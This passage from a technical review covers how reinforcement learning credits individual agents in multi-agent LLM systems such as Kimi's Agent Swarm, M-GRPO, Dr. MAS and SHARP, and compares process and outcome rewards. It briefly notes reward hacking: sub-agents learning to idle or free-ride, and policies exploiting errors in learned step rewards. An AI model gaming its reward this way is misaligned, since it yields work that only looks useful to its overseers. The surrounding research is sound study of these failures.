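The simplest solution is to give the final reward to every agent that took part. This allows free-riding, where an agent is rewarded for a result it did not contribute to. For example, a sub-agent that returns an empty report gets the same reward as the one that did the work.

As with routine turns, the credit for an empty report that makes no difference cancels out over many attempts, but the advantage of doing the work may be too small to detect. Suppose careful work by one sub-agent raises the team's success rate from 50% to 52%. The reward for a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average reward needs about 625 attempts for its standard error to fall to 0.02, the size of the effect. In a larger team, each agent's effect on the outcome is usually even smaller.

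Penalizing effort can make idling the better choice for a sub-agent. *s$^3$* (2026), a method for training teams of four small Qwen3 agents, includes a penalty for token use. If each agent were penalized for its own tokens but shared the reward, idling could reduce a sub-agent's penalty by 0.03, while the lower success rate would reduce its reward by only 0.02. The sub-agent would learn to idle, even if the team as a whole did worse.

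### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI trains only the orchestrator, so it doesn't have to divide the reward among sub-agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes Agent Swarm, in which the orchestrator creates sub-agents as needed and runs them in parallel. The sub-agents come from fixed earlier versions of the model. Training treats their reports as observations from the environment, like web search results.

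The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents: ambiguous credit and unstable training. A frozen sub-agent still makes mistakes that lower the orchestrator's reward. But its error rate for a given instruction stays the same throughout training, so its mistakes add ordinary noise, without the non-stationarity that arises when both levels learn at once. The environment does change when the Kimi Team switches from small sub-agents to larger ones partway through training, which it does to save computing time.

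The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r_{PARL} = \lambda_1\, r_{parallel} + \lambda_2\, r_{finish} + r_{perf}$$

PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning. Of its reward terms, $r_{perf}$ scores the final result, and $r_{parallel}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it can settle into doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. Alone, $r_{parallel}$ would encourage the orchestrator to create many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so $r_{finish}$ rewards it for sub-tasks the sub-agents complete.

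Both extra terms help when the orchestrator would otherwise never create sub-agents. They lead it to try delegating often enough to learn from the final reward when delegating helps. The Kimi Team reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

The system also limits time, measured in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S_{main}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{sub,i}^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

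At stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{main}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{sub,i}^{(t)}$. The stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. For example, if the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 20, the stage has 21 critical steps. Dividing the same 42 sub-agent steps evenly would reduce this to 15. Adding a fourth sub-agent that takes five steps would not change the original count of 21 unless it took over work from the slowest one.

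Freezing the sub-agents doesn't show which of the orchestrator's own decisions mattered. PARL builds on a training objective that, like GRPO, gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If the orchestrator delegates the washing well and the cabinet search badly, both decisions get equal credit.

### What the swarm achieved

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three tests. BrowseComp consists of difficult web research questions, WideSearch requires collecting many pieces of information, and the company's own Swarm Bench contains large jobs such as reading over 100 documents.

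| Test | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | — | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | — | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also needed only a third to less than a quarter of the single agent's time to reach a given score.

The middle column gives the single agent's BrowseComp score with context management, which here means discarding the agent's history when it grows too long. This raised the score by 14.3 points, leaving the swarm only 3.5 points ahead. Sub-agents also keep histories short, since each one receives only its own part of the task, so much of the swarm's 17.8-point gain over the plain single agent may come from shorter histories. The later model Kimi K3 can process a million tokens at once, and Kimi (2026) reports that it scores 91.2% on BrowseComp with context management and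 90.4% without it. This part of a swarm's advantage may therefore shrink as models handle longer histories.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a separate test of orchestrators, measures separately how many sub-agents run at once and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Kimi K2.5 therefore delegates readily, but some of its parallel work saves no time.

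### What freezing gives up

A frozen sub-agent can't learn from the swarm's tasks. If it often misreads a certain kind of web page, the orchestrator can learn to phrase the request differently or avoid such pages, but the sub-agent will keep misreading them. It also can't adapt to the way the orchestrator writes instructions. These limitations should matter less when the sub-agents are already competent, as copies of a strong model are likely to be.

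The Kimi K2.5 results compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show how much performance is lost by freezing the sub-agents. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing a frozen sub-agent with one that continues to train. A main agent plans and a sub-agent searches the web, each a separate copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B. After a first stage in which both learned the required formats, one version continued to train both agents and another froze the sub-agent.

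Training both the orchestrator and the sub-agent gave better results throughout the second stage on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, three tests of web research and tool use. The version with a frozen sub-agent had the second-highest training rewards, and a single agent had the lowest. The single agent trained on half as many GPUs, so its result is less informative. The comparison between the two multi-agent versions is more direct, but the trained sub-agent also learned from a language model's judgments of its work, so the benefit may depend partly on that extra feedback.

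Moonshot AI has not said in its descriptions of later swarms that it stopped freezing sub-agents. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* names PARL as the training method, as does Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, which covers the K3 version and gives a maximum of 300 sub-agents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* explains that only the orchestrator is trained, comparing it to a football coach and the sub-agents to players. The K3 launch post doesn't discuss swarm training, and the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on agent tasks but not how sub-agents learn.

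Other systems also freeze the lower level. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor with GRPO while its sub-agents stay fixed, though it also tests a version that trains both.

### Separate rewards for the main agent and sub-agents

Hong and colleagues' method, M-GRPO, rewards the main agent for a correct answer (weight 0.9) and a valid format (0.1). The sub-agent's reward combines three scores:

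$$R_S = 0.1\, r_{format} + 0.4\, r_{correct}^{main} + 0.5\, r_{expert}$$

The middle term is the main agent's score for correctness, and $r_{expert}$ is a language model's rating of how well the sub-agent did its own sub-task. An invalid format reduces the whole reward to zero. If the rating is 1 for good work and 0 for poor work, a sub-agent with a valid format gets the following rewards.

| Sub-agent's work | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
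|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Good work in a failed attempt earns slightly more than poor work in a successful one, so a free-rider no longer earns as much as a sub-agent that contributes. This is a softer form of feudal reward hiding, much like FuN's mixture of rewards. Hong and colleagues explain that a larger weight on the final answer would add noise from other agents' mistakes, while a larger weight on the rating would encourage work that looks good but doesn't help. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognizes useful work.

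M-GRPO then compares rewards separately for main agents and sub-agents. The main agent attempts each question eight times and gets the usual GRPO advantage. The sub-agent's advantage uses the mean and standard deviation of sub-agent rewards across the same attempts.

The number of sub-agent calls varies between attempts, so M-GRPO adjusts each attempt that uses the sub-agent to eight calls. If an attempt has two calls, M-GRPO adds randomly chosen copies of them until there are eight, and if it has ten, M-GRPO drops two at random. The copies add no new information, but each of these attempts now has equal influence on the sub-agent's average. Without this adjustment, an attempt with ten calls would count five times as much as one with two.

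### A separate baseline for each agent

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, keep one shared reward but change its baseline. If $R^i$ is the final reward of attempt $i$, agent $k$ gets

$$A^{i,k} = \frac{R^i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the steps at which agent $k$ was active. Ordinary GRPO uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all attempts.

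The difference is greatest for agents that act rarely. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, and the search agent acts only twice, once in a successful attempt and once in the failed one. GRPO gives it +0.38 for the success and −2.65 for the failure. With its own baseline, the agent gets +1 and −1.

The separate baseline also fits the search agent's decision. The search agent doesn't choose whether to take part, so it shouldn't get the blame if attempts that require a search fail more often. It should only learn which searches work better than others. The calling agent's own advantage covers the choice to search.

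Feng and colleagues were mainly concerned with stability. They showed that the expected squared size of agent $k$'s gradient under GRPO is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

apart from a correction term that is usually small. In the example, this factor is about 3.6. With separate baselines, it is always 1. Large gradients can cause sudden changes in the policy, and in their experiments GRPO produced frequent spikes that the separate baselines largely removed.

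Dr. MAS was tested on mathematics and question answering. In mathematics, one agent solved problems and another checked the solutions. In question answering, the agents handled checking, searching and answering. Accuracy is averaged over 16 tries per question.

| Task and model | Agents share one model? | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | yes | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | no | 57.5 | 61.1 |
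| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | yes | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | no | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | no | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | no | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues summarize these as relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 points. Three quarters of the gain in search comes from the last row, where the team of agents trained with GRPO stopped calling the search agent. In the other three search settings, Dr. MAS gained only about 1.8 points on average. A single 7B agent trained with GRPO reached 42.1 on the search questions, so the multi-agent design added little.

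Dr. MAS doesn't identify which agents contributed within an attempt. If two agents each act once in every attempt, they have the same baseline and always get the same advantage, even if only one of them contributes to the result.

### Shapley credit

To measure a contribution directly, an algorithm can ask how the team would have done without a particular worker. Leave-one-out credit is the difference between the team's result with and without that worker. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages what the worker adds to every possible smaller team:

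$$\phi_m = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{m\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all workers, $S$ is a team that doesn't include worker $m$, and $v(S)$ is that team's expected reward. Weighting by the fraction is equivalent to averaging what $m$ adds when it joins, over every order in which the workers could join one at a time.

Suppose worker A alone succeeds 20% of the time, worker B alone succeeds 40% of the time, and the two together always succeed. With neither worker, the team never succeeds.

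| | Credit for A | Credit for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins, then B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B joins, then A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The workers' separate success rates add up to 0.6, so 0.4 of the reward exists only because they work together. The Shapley value splits this 0.4 equally between them. Leave-one-out gives the full 0.4 to each worker, so its credits total 1.4.

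This double counting does less harm in training than it might seem. The team's performance without A doesn't depend on A's behavior, so a change in that behavior that raises A's leave-one-out credit by 0.1 also raises the team's expected reward by 0.1. Redundancy is a more serious problem. If A and B can each do the whole task alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, whereas the Shapley value would give each 0.5.

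But exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of workers grows. With $n$ workers, they require a rerun for every smaller team, including the empty one, which makes $2^n-1$ reruns in addition to the original attempt. Leave-one-out requires only $n$ reruns.

| Workers | Leave-one-out reruns | Exact Shapley reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
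| 300 | 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

These figures assume one rerun per team, but each team needs several if outcomes vary by chance. Estimating the Shapley value from a sample of joining orders takes fewer reruns but adds noise.

### SHARP removes one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a method called SHARP, whose name refers to Shapley credit. To keep the cost down, however, SHARP actually computes leave-one-out credit. It masks one worker's contribution, keeps the rest of the attempt unchanged and checks whether the final answer is still correct:

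$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau)-R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

Here $\tau$ is the original attempt and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the attempt with worker $m$ masked. Since a final answer scores 1 or 0, the credit is 1 if the worker turned a failure into a success, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

In a published example, a planner had to determine what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. With a search worker's report, it correctly answered 92%. Without the report, it answered 85% from memory, so the worker's credit was 1.

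In SHARP, the planner acts as the orchestrator. Its credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. If it creates one essential worker and one that makes no difference, its credit is $0.5\lambda$ instead of the $\lambda$ it would get with the essential worker alone. This discourages the planner from creating unnecessary workers, although a harmful worker lowers its credit no more than a useless one does.

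Each agent's total reward is

$$\bar R_m = 0.9\,R(\tau) + 0.9\,R_m^{mc} + 0.1\,R_m^{tool}$$

where $R_m^{mc}$ is the credit just described and $R_m^{tool}$ measures whether the agent's tool calls were valid. SHARP then normalizes the totals separately for each agent. Before this step, an essential worker in a successful attempt gets 1.8 and an idle one gets 0.9, leaving aside the tool reward. The method therefore weakens free-riding but doesn't eliminate it.

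Masking has other limits. If worker B has copied worker A's finding into its own report, masking A changes nothing, so A gets no credit. If two workers each make a mistake that would ruin the answer by itself, masking either one still leaves a failure, so neither gets blamed.

Errors in the answer key also carry over into the credit. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that there were no formal parties then, and the planner answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The published analysis classifies the worker as harmful, so the worker received negative credit for a correct report.

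### What SHARP's credit bought

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering tests, 1.75 points higher than MATPO, the best competing method, which gives all agents the same reward. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent methods are measured against the average of several baselines, some of them untrained.

A more direct test varied the fraction of workers that received individual credit. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, accuracy was 47.00% when none did and 50.76% when all did. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60%, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00%. The combined gain of 3.76 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that better delegation and better execution reinforce each other. But the test set had only 200 questions, so the combined gain is seven or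 eight more correct answers.

Assigning individual credit nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, so heavy use could offset some of the extra training compute.

Masking also gives a rough measure of how many sub-agents affect the result. SHARP raised the share of useful sub-agents from 11.03% to 12.96% and reduced the share of harmful ones from 5.48% to 4.40%. Even after training, about 83% made no difference when masked. Some of these may have done good work that another agent duplicated, or good work in an attempt that failed for other reasons, so they weren't necessarily all free-riding. Because most sub-agents received zero individual credit, the shared reward still provided most of their learning signal.

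### Newer ways to train orchestrators

Work from the second half of 2026 examines each delegation in more detail. In *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator sets a milestone, divides it into sub-tasks and assigns each one to an agent from a pool. Each agent has a profile describing its abilities, cost and tools. Reinforcement learning then has to credit the choice of both sub-task and agent, since a sensible sub-task can fail if it goes to an agent without the right tools.

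*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) goes further and has the orchestrator choose a sub-goal, the background information to pass on, a set of tools and a budget for every new sub-agent. Any of these could cause a failure. In the cup task, a sub-agent might look in the wrong cabinet because the orchestrator never passed on where the cup belonged. The final reward arrives only after several sub-agents have finished, each often taking dozens of steps, and it can't identify which choice caused the failure. The method therefore uses feedback from the sub-agents to supervise the orchestrator's individual decisions through self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher.

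*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) provides a formal model for training all the agents, in which the orchestrator and each worker have their own policies. At each call, the orchestrator picks a worker and selects which earlier outputs that worker will read. It eventually stops and receives one reward between 0 and 1. Credit assignment therefore has to cover the choice of inputs as well as the choice of worker. If a worker gives a bad answer after reading a faulty report, the blame may belong to the worker that wrote the report or to the orchestrator that passed it on.

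## Does rewarding each step make learning cheaper than rewarding the result?

Some of the methods described so far score intermediate work as well as the result. STEP-HRL rewards each finished sub-task, and M-GRPO uses a language model to rate the sub-agent's work. These process rewards give the agent more feedback per attempt, but a person or a program has to produce them. They reduce the total work of training only if producing them takes less work than the attempts they save.

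### Feedback and reward models

A developer can label either the result of each attempt or every step in it. The developer can then train a reward model to predict these labels for new attempts. An outcome reward model scores the whole attempt, and a process reward model scores each step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) point out in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the kind of feedback doesn't determine the kind of reward model, so a developer who has only results can still train a model to score steps. The outcome reward model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) comes close to this. After each step, it predicts whether the final answer will be right, so it is effectively a critic. The paper's process reward model instead predicts whether all the steps so far are correct.

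These predictions can differ. In the failed attempt at the cup task, opening the wrong cabinet is a mistake, but the agent can still notice it and put the cup in the right one. Its chance of success at that point was 0.3 in the earlier example.

| Source of the step score | What it measures | Score after opening the wrong cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | whether the step is correct | incorrect |
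| Sampled continuations | share of new attempts from here that succeed | about 0.3 |
| Learned critic | predicted chance of success | 0.3 if the critic is accurate |

Sampled continuations replace human labor with computing time. After each step, the agent restarts from the resulting state and finishes the task several times. Some methods then count a step as good if any continuation succeeds. If each continuation has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time, so the wrong cabinet would nearly always count as a good step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) object to this approach in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* because a step that can still lead to a correct answer isn't necessarily correct.

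The number of extra turns also rises quickly with the length of the attempt. In the cup task, running eight continuations after each of the first five turns takes 120 turns if each continuation uses all the turns that remain. The same procedure takes 39,600 turns for a 100-turn attempt. A critic doesn't need these continuations because it learns from complete attempts, but its scores are only as good as its predictions.

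### Early results in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade school math word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human raters found a mistake in the reasoning.

The process feedback came in two forms. The first was the written solutions supplied with GSM8K, which the model learned to imitate. The second was 9,856 step labels on 1,560 of the model's own solutions. Annotators produced these labels by marking the first major mistake in each solution. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The table gives error rates in percent.

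| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of written solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then learning from the outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
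| Imitation, then learning from the process reward model | process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating written solutions, but the reasoning behind those answers was faulty much more often. That difference comes from the written solutions, so it is little evidence about step rewards. Once the model had imitated those solutions, using the outcome reward model or the process reward model gave almost the same results. The raters often disagreed about the reasoning, so differences of a point or less mean little. The process reward model also started from the trained outcome reward model, so it had learned from both outcome and process labels.

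Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason for the similarity. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Checking the steps seems to have been an effective way to predict whether the answer was correct, at least on these problems.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Their annotators labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The reward models, built on GPT-4, ranked many solutions to each test problem. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step could give a long solution a low score.

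The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it outperformed the outcome reward model however many solutions it had to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two large models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test with small ones. The large process reward model replaced the human annotators and labeled the same sets of solutions, either step by step or as a whole. Step labels gave better results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than checking the final answer, which rewards solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made the step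 labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The study by Lightman and colleagues is good evidence that step labels train better reward models for judging solutions to difficult math problems. It doesn't show that step labels train better problem solvers, because the researchers never used the reward models to update the model that wrote the solutions.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 rewarded only results

When DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by reinforcement learning, it rewarded the final result and gave up on process reward models. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1*, lists three difficulties. General reasoning has no clear division into steps. Judging a step is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. The policy is also likely to exploit errors in a learned step reward, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates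 training. DeepSeek-AI still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had used them.

For agents, the first difficulty is smaller because each turn is a natural step. Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the second difficulty by deriving step scores from results. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 for assigning credit in language models, and 35 of them deal at least partly with agents.

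### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues asked whether results contain enough information to replace step rewards. In their setting, each step has its own reward, and the agent tries to maximize the sum. It learns offline from stored attempts that record only this sum.

Their method fits a reward model to the totals. It looks for a step reward $\hat r$ whose sum over each stored attempt is as close as possible to the recorded total. It then fills in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and runs any ordinary offline learning algorithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most, up to a constant,

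$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of turns, $n$ is the number of stored attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures coverage, or how well the stored attempts represent what $\pi$ would do:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

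The numerator is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at turn $h$, and the denominator is the same probability for the policy that produced the data. If $\pi$ always opens the right cabinet and that policy did so half the time, the ratio is 2.

Earlier analyses of learning from totals compared the probabilities of whole attempts. Suppose a task has 100 turns with two choices each, the old policy chose at random, and earlier choices don't affect later states. The coverage of individual actions is then 2, but the coverage of whole attempts is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of individual actions is enough, so learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, except for factors polynomial in $H$.

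The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. If the fitted model scores picking up the cup 0.3 too high and washing it 0.3 too low, every attempt that includes both still has the right total. But this error does not affect comparisons between policies that do both.

A harmful error would affect some routes and not others. Suppose the agent can get the cup from the counter or a drawer, and the model overscores only the counter route. What happens after the agent picks up the cup doesn't depend on where it found it, so no single correction to the later rewards can fix the totals for both routes. The error is therefore detectable wherever the data cover both routes well. States where such errors remain must be rare in the data, and $\pi$ can visit them at most $C(\pi)$ times as often as they appear there.

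This argument holds only if different routes can lead to the same state. A language model's state usually includes its whole history, and in that case two different routes cannot end in the same state. Jia and colleagues note that when each state contains all the preceding text, coverage of individual actions is essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts. Their result therefore applies best to agents whose situation can be described by a compact state, such as the contents of a kitchen.

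### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards estimated from continuations. They proved that the advantage function of any reference policy $\mu$ is a valid process reward. The reason is an identity that relates the returns $J$ of two policies:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that maximizes the sum of these advantages also maximizes the original return. Continuations directly estimate $Q^\mu$, the expected return after an action, but a policy that maximizes the sum of $Q^\mu$ may not maximize the original return.

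For example, suppose the cup can go in either of two cabinets. The easy one has a loose shelf, so placing the cup there works 60% of the time whatever the agent does. The other has a latch, which the reference policy opens correctly 10% of the time. An agent that opens it correctly always succeeds. The reference policy picks each cabinet half the time, so its overall chance of success is 0.35.

| Best use of each cabinet | Q of choosing it | Q of the next action | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages | Actual success rate |
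|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose shelf | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.25 | 0.6 |
| Latch | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.65 | 1.0 |

An agent rewarded with $Q$ at every turn would choose the loose shelf, because those rewards count the same prospect of success twice. With advantages, each turn is rewarded only for how much it changes that prospect, and the agent chooses the latched cabinet. The agent still has to look ahead, because choosing the latched cabinet has an advantage of −0.25 by itself. The guarantee also assumes accurate advantages in every state a policy might reach, and estimating those over many turns takes a lot of resources.

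### What a polynomial factor costs at 100 turns

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) proved that with good coverage, learning from total rewards takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts of $H$ turns each to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. Apart from logarithmic factors, an algorithm can achieve this and none can do better in the worst case. The corresponding minimum with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. If an algorithm reaches that minimum, learning from totals takes $H$ times as many attempts, or 100 times as many at 100 turns.

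The hard case in their proof has predictable transitions, two actions and good coverage, so the extra factor comes only from combining 100 rewards into one noisy number.

But cutting the number of attempts a hundredfold doesn't necessarily cut the cost a hundredfold. If 1,000 attempts with step rewards replace 100,000 attempts rewarded only by their total, the 1,000 attempts, at 100 steps each, still need 100,000 step labels. Suppose an attempt costs \$0.50 to run and a program checks the result for free.

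| Feedback | Attempts | Running cost | Labeling cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results, checked automatically | 100,000 | \$50,000 | \$0 | \$50,000 |
| Steps, at \$1 per human label | 1,000 | \$500 | \$100,000 | \$100,500 |
| Steps, at \$0.05 per automatic label | 1,000 | \$500 | \$5,000 | \$5,500 |

At this length, step labels are cheaper only if one label costs less than running and checking about one whole attempt. In cases easier than the worst one, step labels save fewer attempts, so each label must cost even less.

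The cup task doesn't quite fit this comparison, because its true reward is zero until the last turn. The agent would learn very little from seeing those zeros. A useful step label has to add information the reward doesn't contain, such as whether the cup is clean.

Ren and Xie's second result, which is closer to such tasks, concerns attempts that succeed only if every step does, so the return is a product of step rewards rather than a sum. The number of attempts needed to learn from results can then grow as $2^H$, even with good coverage of individual actions. If each turn has one right action out of two and the old policy chose at random, only one attempt in $2^H$ succeeds, and the failures provide almost no information. With step labels, a single attempt would be enough to identify the right action at every turn.

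This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result. To turn the product into a sum, the state would have to record whether the agent had made a mistake so far. The old policy would almost never reach the last turn without a mistake, so coverage would be exponentially poor.

Trained language models don't choose at random, and their accuracy on each turn greatly affects how often they complete a long task. An agent that gets each turn right 99% of the time completes 100 turns without a mistake in 37% of attempts. At 90%, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts. Rewarding only the result can therefore work for a competent agent, but it gives a weaker one almost no successes to learn from.

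Learning online, where the agent gathers its own experience, has similar limits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from results in a polynomial number of attempts if some fixed mixture of experience could cover everything the candidate policies might do. Without that condition, the gap between learning from results and learning from step rewards can be exponential in the complexity of the reward function, even in a task with only two steps. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the agent may never gather the experience that would correct the model.

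Worked solutions are another kind of step feedback. They show the learner which steps to take rather than scoring the steps it took. For certain simple models that generate binary sequences, *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of worked examples needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence. But someone still has to write out every step of each example.

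### A claimed n/log n advantage

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives a more specific figure for training a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, a verifier for chains of $n$ steps needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

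The main assumption is that different models can reason differently and still produce the same distribution of answers. This is plausible for language models, but the advantage doesn't follow from the bounds in the thesis. With $T$ examples and a constant $d$ for the complexity of the models, these are

$$\text{error with step labels}\le \frac{d\,n\ln(T/n)}{T},\qquad \text{error with outcome labels}\ge \frac{d\,n\ln T}{T}$$

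The two expressions differ only by a factor of $\ln T/\ln(T/n)$. For $n = 20$ steps and $T = 100{,}000$ examples, that factor is 1.35, far below 6.7. The longer proof in the appendix gives sample counts for which learning from outcome labels takes no more examples than learning from step labels.

The argument for the lower bound also has a gap. It relies on the claim that a learner with only outcome labels must find which step is faulty, but the verifier only has to judge whether the chain reaches the right answer.

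In Guo's experiment, outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels on MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for noisy labels. The result is evidence that step labels require fewer examples on those problems, but it can't confirm the formula, since a ratio of $n/3$ would fit just as well. Testing the formula would require measuring the ratio at several solution lengths.

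### Judging an agent's steps

An agent's step is often harder to judge than a step in mathematics, which an expert can usually check from the lines above it. For example, a web search that finds nothing may waste time or rule out a wrong answer. Zhang examined 42 credit assignment methods in detail and found that 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

Continuations are also less reliable outside a simulator. Giving a model the same text again doesn't restore the web page, files or server it was using, so the new attempt may start from a different state.

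Records of past attempts may not settle the question either. In Zhang's example, a hidden condition determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every attempt succeeds. Action A might work under any condition while B works only under the condition in which the agent chose it, or the reverse might be true. The records are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the text, actions and results can determine which action deserves more credit.

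Two methods called AgentPRM nevertheless estimate step values from results. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) runs the agent many times, averages the results that follow each action, and trains a process reward model to predict them. The agent then learns to choose actions with high predicted values, and the cycle repeats. 3-billion-parameter models trained this way outperformed a GPT-4o baseline in ALFWorld. The predictions are $Q$-values, but the agent maximizes them one turn at a time instead of adding them up, so it avoids the double counting in the cabinet example. The other AgentPRM, by Xi and colleagues (2025), reduces the need for sampling by bootstrapping with GAE. Its scores reflect both an action's chance of leading to success and the progress the action makes.

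Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, need neither step labels nor extra continuations. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ to prefer successful attempts to failed ones. The reward for a turn is

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

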